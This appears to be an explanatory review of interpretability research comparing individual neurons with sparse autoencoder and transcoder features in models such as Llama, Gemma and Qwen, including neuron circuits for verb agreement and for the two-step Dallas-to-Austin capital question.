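Over three-quarters of the groups scored above zero in the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. That threshold is low, because about half would pass it even if the descriptions were irrelevant, and average similarities of 0.22 and 0.20 are enough to pass it. The groups did about as well as or better than features from published sparse autoencoders. They also outperformed autoencoders with the same number of features trained on the same texts, though autoencoders usually train on much more data.

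The steering test measures whether a unit affects what the model writes. The model continues the words "I think that" while the experimenters amplify a group or its negative at seven strengths. GPT-4o mini rates how clearly the continuations express the concept and how fluent they are. Groups scored higher than autoencoder features in all tested layers. They often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average vector for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences about the concept.

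This is better evidence than the detection scores because it comes from changing the model. But each unit's score is its best result across all strengths and both signs. In later layers, the descriptions also come from the tokens that the unit makes more or less likely, so a high score there partly means that raising the probability of certain words produces text containing them. Both choices apply to every method, so they affect the absolute scores more than the ranking.

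Groups with related meanings also share neurons. When Shafran and colleagues factorised the groups into fewer and fewer groups, those for single weekdays in GPT-2 small merged into groups for parts of the week and then into one for days in general. The seven weekday groups shared many neurons with each other but few with randomly chosen groups.

The researchers then amplified parts of these groups in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven groups raised every weekday's logit by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found in only one day's group raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others, with only two of the 42 effects on other days being positive.

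A concept can therefore depend on both a general set of neurons and a specific set. This helps to explain why single neurons look polysemantic, since a neuron in the general set responds to all seven days. Those neurons may also respond to things other than days. With fewer than 500 groups, the method finds common patterns and could easily miss a neuron's rarer uses.

### Neurons and learned features on the same tests

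Autoencoders and transcoders can represent far more concepts than a few hundred groups can. To see whether these features are also easier to interpret than neurons, Ye and colleagues put both through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. They treated each neuron's activation as a feature and its value vector as the feature's direction. These are their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

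| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons per token | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Detecting properties of a text | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Separating correlated properties | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

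For the first measure, a language model describes a unit and then predicts from the description whether the unit is active on new text. The second uses simple classifiers trained on the units to recognise properties such as sentiment. The third tests whether removing a few units can eliminate one property, such as gender, without damaging another that often occurs with it, such as profession. Absorption measures how often a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, is split among several features.

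Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features offer very limited advantages over neurons. On the first measure, the ten strongest neurons do nearly as well as the autoencoder. But with all neurons included, the score is only 0.031 above their random-weights baseline, compared with 0.103 for the autoencoder, so neurons look as interpretable as learned features only if one ignores most of the neurons' activity.

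On the second measure, the ten strongest neurons do worse than random weights. On the third, the autoencoder scores about four times as high as the neurons, both here and in Llama 3.1 8B, although Ye and colleagues warn that this measure is unstable. The neurons get a perfect absorption score, but random weights do almost as well, because a concept that no unit represents cannot be split.

One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, and found a recognisable pattern in 14 units from the full set of neurons, 18 from the version with ten neurons per token, 15 from the autoencoder and 27 from the transcoder. The transcoder's lead over the full set would be unlikely to arise by chance, but most of it comes from superficial patterns such as single words. The number of units with a conceptual pattern was similar for every kind, from 8 to 11.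 With one annotator and 50 units of each kind, the inspection could easily have missed modest differences.

Despite the similar scores, most transcoder features don't closely match any single neuron. Ye and colleagues compared each transcoder feature's output vector with the neurons' value vectors. Only 3.2% of features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron, and 66% had no neuron above 0.3. The researchers suggest that the transcoder may have separated meanings that the neurons mix, or that it may have produced features that the layer doesn't use.

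### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found far more agreement between features and neurons. They first identified the input direction to which a gated neuron responds. For strong activations, Swish hardly changes a positive gate value, so the activation is roughly the product of the gate and the up-projection. This product can be rewritten as

$$(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)=\tfrac14\Bigl[\bigl((u_i+g_i)\cdot x\bigr)^2-\bigl((u_i-g_i)\cdot x\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

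A large positive activation requires an input with a large component along $u_i+g_i$, and a large negative one requires a large component along $u_i-g_i$. Let $e_j$ be the input direction of transcoder feature $j$ and $d_j$ the vector it adds to the output. The feature counts as a "neuron feature" if both directions match the same neuron:

$$|\cos(e_j,\,u_i\pm g_i)|>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad|\cos(d_j,\,v_i)|>\tau,$$

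with $\tau$ equal to 0.6 or 0.7. Such a match is very unlikely by chance. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 entries per vector and 20,480 neuron directions in each layer, and the best match for a random vector would be below 0.1. In most of the 13 public transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the matching features also formed a separate cluster. The table gives some of their results for layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, with $\tau=0.6$:

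| Model | Features in the transcoder | Share that are neuron features | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 164,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
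| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of features but account for about half or more of activations, because they are active over ten times as often as other features. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from almost zero in the early layers to over half from the middle layers onwards.

This result is compatible with the 3.2% that Ye and colleagues found. They counted features regardless of how often each is active, required a similarity of 0.9, and examined a layer halfway through the model, where neuron features are only starting to become common. They also ignored matches with the opposite sign, so they left out features that copy a neuron's negative activations.

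The share of features that copy neurons also depends on the transcoder's size. A layer of Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons, or 43,008 units if positive and negative activations count separately. Its transcoder has about 97,000 features that copy neurons, so many of them must be near-duplicates.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were typically active about a third as often as the matching neurons, mostly when those neurons were strongly active. This may make the features easier to interpret. One test measured how well the texts that activate different units can be told apart. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used texts from the whole range of activations.

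### What the other features contribute

If half of a transcoder's activity copies neurons, the case for using one depends on its other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a sparsified layer that keeps only about the 50 strongest neurons per token. They measured how much of the variance in the layer's output each version fails to reproduce. They also measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and the model with the replacement:

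$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} .$$

It is zero when both models give every token $w$ the same probability.

Without correction, the sparsified layer did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct its output. This gave the layer a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although it still reproduced less of the variance. They found the same pattern in other models. Further corrections reduced the unexplained variance without improving the predictions.

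The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The further corrections support this, but the comparison favours the neurons because the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reproduce a layer's output. Giving the transcoders the same correction would be fairer.

The second test uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output entry changes with each input entry. An active transcoder feature adds a multiple of $d_je_j^{\top}$ to this table. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's, where 1 means the two tables are proportional. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The transcoder therefore matches the layer's local computation poorly, and nearly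 all of the match comes from the neuron features.

Other features can still represent concepts that no neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the unit that best detected each one. The chosen neurons separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.988 out of 1 on average. But on web text, the passage that activated the chosen neuron most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. The neurons detected the phrases only because they responded to something that often occurred with those phrases.

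This also weakens the evidence for neurons from 113 classification tasks, on which the sparsified neurons did at least as well as each of the eight transcoders tested. If a neuron can detect a phrase almost perfectly without representing it, its success on these tasks doesn't show that it represents the concept being classified either.

In another example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and none that responds only to red. Some transcoder features, which combine two to four neurons, are specific to red. These features resemble the groups that Shafran and colleagues found, which suggests that learned features are most useful when they combine a few neurons.

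### Features that depend on the training run

A feature that exists in the model should reappear in a retrained transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer with different random starting values, keeping 64 features active per token. With 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with about 9% of the others. With a million features, the figures were 91% and 1%. Although the transcoder became 32 times as large, the number of features that recurred rose only from 9,800 to 22,000.

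Some of this instability comes from incomplete training. In these transcoders, many of the features that didn't match a neuron stayed close to their random starting directions, which differ between runs. In a transcoder with a different activation function, most features that were ever active moved away from their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that this type also has a substantial number of recurring features that aren't copies of neurons, which they don't examine. The results therefore don't show that only neurons are stable.

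The starting values also affect how many features resemble neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features from neuron directions, 92% ended up with an input direction close to a neuron's, compared with 11% from a random start. Training also reached the same loss faster from neuron directions. Two transcoders can reconstruct a layer equally well with very different features, so good reconstruction alone doesn't show that a transcoder's features are the model's real units.

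### Features that split and absorb one another

The penalty that keeps the number of active features small also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Grindrod gives the example of one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both should be active on "Lily", but the penalty is lower if only the "Lily" feature is active, so the autoencoder may instead learn a feature for women's names other than "Lily". Researchers call this absorption, and it makes a feature's label wrong in cases that are easy to overlook.

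Adding features to an autoencoder can make the problem worse. A small autoencoder might represent a blue square with one feature for blue and one for square. A larger one can have a separate feature for blue squares, which lowers the penalty because only one feature has to be active. Some autoencoders avoid this splitting by reconstructing the activations from nested subsets of the features, so that the smallest subset has to contain general features. However, Shafran and colleagues think the splitting may reflect how models build specific concepts from shared neurons. The weekday groups support this, since they have both shared and separate parts.

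Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that a label based only on the texts that activate a learned feature or a neuron doesn't describe what that feature or neuron changes in the model. They instead compare a feature's weights directly with the model's token vectors. They count a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens.

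On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions. The other features may still have meaning. Liu and Deng set each threshold so that half of the features in one chosen layer would pass. In that layer, about 13% would meet all three conditions if they were independent, and 50% if they always coincided. The test also excludes a feature for contract law if it promotes "clause", "party" and "breach", because these words have different spellings.

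The features that pass affect the output. Liu and Deng set these features to zero one at a time and compared the effect on each feature's main token with the effect of removing another feature of matched size from the same layer. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. An intervention, as well as a label, therefore supports the claim about meaning for these features.

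### Are features the basic parts of meaning?

Splitting and absorption also matter for the philosophical question of whether a word's meaning to a language model consists at least partly in its relations to other words, as holism claims, or is built from basic parts. Language models seem to fit holism because words with similar meanings have similar vectors. But if every vector is a combination of learned features, the meaning of "king" might be built from features for masculine, royal and leader, each present to some degree.

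Grindrod defends holism against this challenge by arguing that features aren't parts of a vector's meaning just because the vector can be rebuilt from them. One could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips, and rebuild many of the words from strips that recur. The strips would be useful for printing words, but we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

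People can often interpret features, unlike paper strips, so he also looks at what the features represent. In a random sample from Gemma 2 2B, he found features for roofing materials, sports injuries, and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. These are too specific to be basic parts that combine to form other meanings. Some autoencoders have up to 34 million features, more than there are words, so they have little need to find a small set of basic parts.

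He also examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where only four features are noticeably active. One responds to "grow" and its forms, and another to words ending in "-ing". The other two concern the first person and verbs about the body. The first feature supplies nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the features don't break that meaning down into anything simpler.

The argument counts against the features that autoencoders currently find, but it doesn't rule out basic parts that a better method might identify. Much of the sample also depends on automatic labels, which can be wrong. Grindrod accepts that better training methods may help and claims only that the view isn't currently plausible.

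Grindrod's alternative treats features as meaningful units on the same level as words, each with its place in a network of similarities. This requires a countable number of features, but directions in a vector space vary continuously, so there are infinitely many directions between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. Grindrod replies that these intermediate directions needn't mean anything, and that the space of meanings is at least partly made up of separate points.

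On this view, two models represent a word in the same way to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both, even if their vectors have different dimensions. Sets of active neurons could likewise reflect meaning through their similarities to one another, even if no single neuron had a meaning of its own. One could test this by training two models from different random starts, finding the texts whose active sets overlap most within each model, and checking whether the same texts are neighbours in both, even when few individual neurons match.

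## Small sets of neurons that control an answer

A neuron can respond strongly to a text and still have no effect on what the model writes next. Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) therefore rank neurons by their effect on one answer, then test how few are enough to produce it. Such a set is called a circuit, meaning a small group of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders because they considered neurons polysemantic and hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues argue that circuits made of plain neurons can be just as small.

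### Estimating a neuron's contribution

Their main test is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence $x$ has a partner $x'$ that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, here "The secretary near the cars". The quantity to explain, $m$, is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

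One could overwrite each neuron in turn and run the model again, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each can act at every token. Arora and colleagues estimate all the contributions at once by multiplying the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes with that activation:

$$c_i=\bigl(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

Four invented neurons show how this differs from ranking by activation:

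| Neuron | Activation, plural subject | Activation, singular subject | Gradient | Contribution | Contribution without a partner sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| C | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

A method that keeps the most active neurons, such as GRIFFIN, would keep A and C. But A is equally active in both sentences, so it can't help the model choose between the two verb forms, and C doesn't affect that choice. B contributes most, although it is weakly active in both sentences. D makes the plural verb more likely by being less active after a plural subject.

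Arora and colleagues also score each neuron separately at each token position, whereas GRIFFIN and CoreInfer pool across the whole text. A neuron can therefore be part of their circuit at the subject but not at the next word.

Many tasks have no natural partner sentences. For these, Arora and colleagues replace $a_i(x')$ with zero, which gives the last column of the table, where the always-active neuron A ranks first. Similarly, in Llama, twelve neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. The researchers removed them by hand because they seemed to carry no information about the task. Always-active neurons therefore rank low by effect only when there is a second sentence for comparison. The twelve may still be necessary for the answer, even if they don't determine which answer the model gives.

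### Holding the nonlinear steps fixed

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can be misleading about large ones. The slope of Swish, for example, is zero at its lowest point, near $z=-1.28$. A neuron that affects the answer only through a gate at that point would receive a score of zero. Integrated Gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. This study uses ten steps.

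Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by whatever constant gives the correct output for the current sentence. At $z=-1.28$, Swish becomes multiplication by 0.22. RelP also holds fixed the attention weights between tokens and the factor by which layer normalisation rescales a vector.

One nonlinear step remains, because a gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose the gate outputs 2 and the up-projection outputs 3, so the activation is 6. Raising the input by 1% raises both numbers by 1% and their product by about 2%. Input times gradient therefore gives 12, twice the correct total, so RelP halves the gradient at this step.

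These changes affect only the estimate, and Arora and colleagues test the resulting circuits on the original model. Because the estimate holds attention fixed, it leaves out any effect a neuron has on where later tokens attend. On a separate benchmark for larger components (whole attention heads and feed-forward layers), RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08. RelP's advantage may therefore be greatest for single neurons.

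### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit $C$, the researchers apply mean ablation to all the neurons outside it and then, in a second run, only to the neurons inside it. With $m(M)$ for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every neuron at its average, the two scores are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

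Suppose the full model scores the correct verb 4.0 higher than the incorrect one, and this gap is 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.3, its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives a gap of 0.85, the circuit's completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

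Faithfulness and completeness are both necessary measures because a model can have backup groups of neurons. If either of two groups is enough to choose the verb, each group alone has a faithfulness of 1. But removing one group changes nothing, so its completeness is also 1, which is the worst score.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb form

The benchmark, from Marks and colleagues, has four sentence templates. The simplest is a subject such as "The parents", and a harder one adds a second noun in a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs and tested the circuit on 40 others.

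With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. This figure counts a neuron once for each position where it belongs to the circuit. A six-token sentence has about 2.75 million neuron-position pairs, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the entries of the layer's output vector, after $W_2$, instead of the neurons in the middle of the layer. When Arora and colleagues ranked both with Integrated Gradients, circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output entries. They attribute this to the neurons' privileged basis, which the output entries lack. The output entries with the largest contributions were concentrated in the last two layers, while the most influential neurons were spread more evenly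 through the model.

Circuits made of autoencoder features were still slightly smaller than those made of neurons with Integrated Gradients, but RelP eliminated the difference. The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Circuits made of neurons were again far smaller than those made of output entries, about 100 times smaller in the 2B model, and were close in size to those made of autoencoder features. Increasing the number of features in the 2B model from about 16,000 to 65,000 made little difference.

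This answers only part of the case for autoencoders. Marks and colleagues objected to neurons because they are hard to interpret, and a circuit of 200 neurons that each respond to several things may be harder to understand than a circuit of 200 features. A circuit also has far more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

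Another reason 200 neurons are enough is that they only have to supply whether the subject is singular or plural. All the sentences in a template have the same structure, so the average activations of the other neurons still contain everything these sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. Attention also keeps running, because the test overwrites only feed-forward neurons. In a version without partner sentences, the researchers set the other neurons to zero instead. Circuits made of neurons were still the smallest, but the researchers show this only in graphs.

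Both scores also depend only on the difference between two logits, so a circuit could reproduce the gap between "have" and "has" perfectly even if the model now gave an unrelated word a higher logit than either. The 40 held-out pairs follow the same template as the 300 used for selection, so they show that the circuit works for other nouns, but not whether it works for other kinds of sentence. Applying the circuit from one template to the other three would be a harder test.

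*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of a different method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes training models with most of their weights at zero, then extracting the circuit that performs a task. The post replicates the main results but gives four lines of evidence that the extracted circuits don't work the way the original model does. It warns that judging circuits purely by their size and task performance can produce misleading explanations. The warning also applies to the agreement circuits, though probably less strongly, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by estimated contribution and don't search for the smallest set that performs well.

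### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A question that takes two steps shows more about what the neurons do. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first work out the state and then its capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which replaces the feed-forward layers with a type of transcoder. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without training a replacement.

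The researchers kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most probable next tokens, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They took the neurons' labels from a database in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The database contains the best-scoring of 20 automatic descriptions for each neuron.

Arora and colleagues then picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful labels. These fell into six groups: the word "capital", the word "state", the city of Dallas, the state of Texas, answering with a capital, and answering "Austin". The Texas group, which represents the intermediate step, has just two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21.

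The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, but Arora and colleagues already knew those groups when they selected 23 of the 257 neurons. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas, so it could just as well belong to the Texas group. One of the "Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

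Changing the neurons' activations gives better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model still named state capitals, but of other states, as one would expect if these neurons supply the state and others turn it into a capital. However, they tested only one question and chose the factor separately for each group. Changing pairs of other influential neurons by the same factors would show how unusual the effect is.

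They tested one neuron in layer 23 on all 50 questions. Its label mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state "in a majority of examples". They give no exact percentage.

### Repeating the test with automatic groups

In *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers repeated the analysis without choosing neurons by hand. They sorted the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups, putting neurons together if they depended on the same words in the question and had similar effects on the possible answers. A language model then labeled the groups. The table shows what happened when the researchers set some of these groups to zero. Percentages are probabilities of the next token, and "Los" is the start of "Los Angeles".

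| Correct answer | Group set to zero | Most probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Austin | "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Sacramento | "Los Angeles California" | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% |
| Sacramento | "capital city first token" | California 87.1%, CA 3.8% |
| Atlanta | "Georgia Savannah" | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |
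| Atlanta | "capital city first token" | Georgia 96.5%, GA 0.8% |

The unmodified model answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group of neurons that makes it answer with a capital, the model names the state instead in all three questions. This agrees well with the result for the single neuron in layer 23.

The evidence for the intermediate state is weaker. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group greatly lowers the probability of "Austin" but leaves it the most probable answer, and removing the Californian group hardly affects "Sacramento". The model seems to answer "Georgia" to the third question in any case, since that answer has a probability of about 63% to 65% after the removal of several groups that hardly matter. Removing the "Georgia Savannah" group nearly eliminates "Atlanta" but makes "Georgia" more probable, which is odd if those neurons represent Georgia. Perhaps the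 state's name also reaches the answer by another route, such as attention to the city's name.

The automatic method also puts the city and the state into one group, so zeroing that group can't show that the model goes from Dallas to Texas before it gets to Austin. A more informative test would replace the state neurons' activations with those from a question about California, which should make the model answer "Sacramento" to the question about Dallas.

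*Do we need sparsity afterall?* provides some informal outside support for working with plain neurons. The experimenter spent about 20 hours on Gemma 2 2B, comparing neurons across prompts and changing their activations. The paper concludes that sparse features are helpful but not strictly necessary for limited causal analysis, and that it's uncertain how far this generalises. It doesn't repeat the agreement or capitals experiments.

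### Influential neurons with several meanings

Some neurons in the agreement circuit affect the answer without having a single clear meaning. Arora and colleagues examined the text that most strongly activated neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. One neuron in layer 17 fits its role well because it is positive on plural nouns in several languages. But a neuron in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Another neuron in that layer is positive on the English "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

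Some, but not all, of this variety disappears if a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate units. A neuron in layer 19 has negative activations on English plural subjects, but its positive activations are less consistent and seem to favour plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. The neuron contributes to the choice between "have" and "has" whether or not one description covers all of these activations.

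ADAG's labels avoid part of the problem by describing only what neurons do in a given set of prompts. A language model and an expert each described how hand-picked groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit affect the possible answers. The model's descriptions predicted those effects with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. But the scores would be the same if a neuron that promotes state capitals in these prompts did something unrelated in recipes, because the prompts contain no recipes.

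The words next to a strong activation may also not be enough to explain it. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on more distant text. This calculation excludes the identical marker at the start of every text, although they attribute most of the activation in later layers to that marker.

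When Llama adds two numbers, some neurons have a very precise role that their labels don't describe. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depends on the last digit of the result. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a neuron contributes more to a random sum with the chosen last digit than to a random sum without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means no relation, and values near 0 or 1 mean a close one. They found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 for each of the ten digits.

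To check whether such a wide search would find neurons for any property at all, they also looked for neurons that depend on the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no simple connection with the last digit. They found none, as all the values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

A neuron in layer 21 identifies sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, with a value of 0.999, but its label describes the word "and" before lists. If both descriptions are right, the neuron has at least two roles. A neuron in layer 28 identifies sums ending in 7 with a value of 0.990, and its label describes the digits just before the 7 in years such as 2017 and 1797. In both cases, the neuron could represent that the next digit is a 7. One could test this by setting the neuron to zero in texts about history and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting years that end in 7 but not other years.
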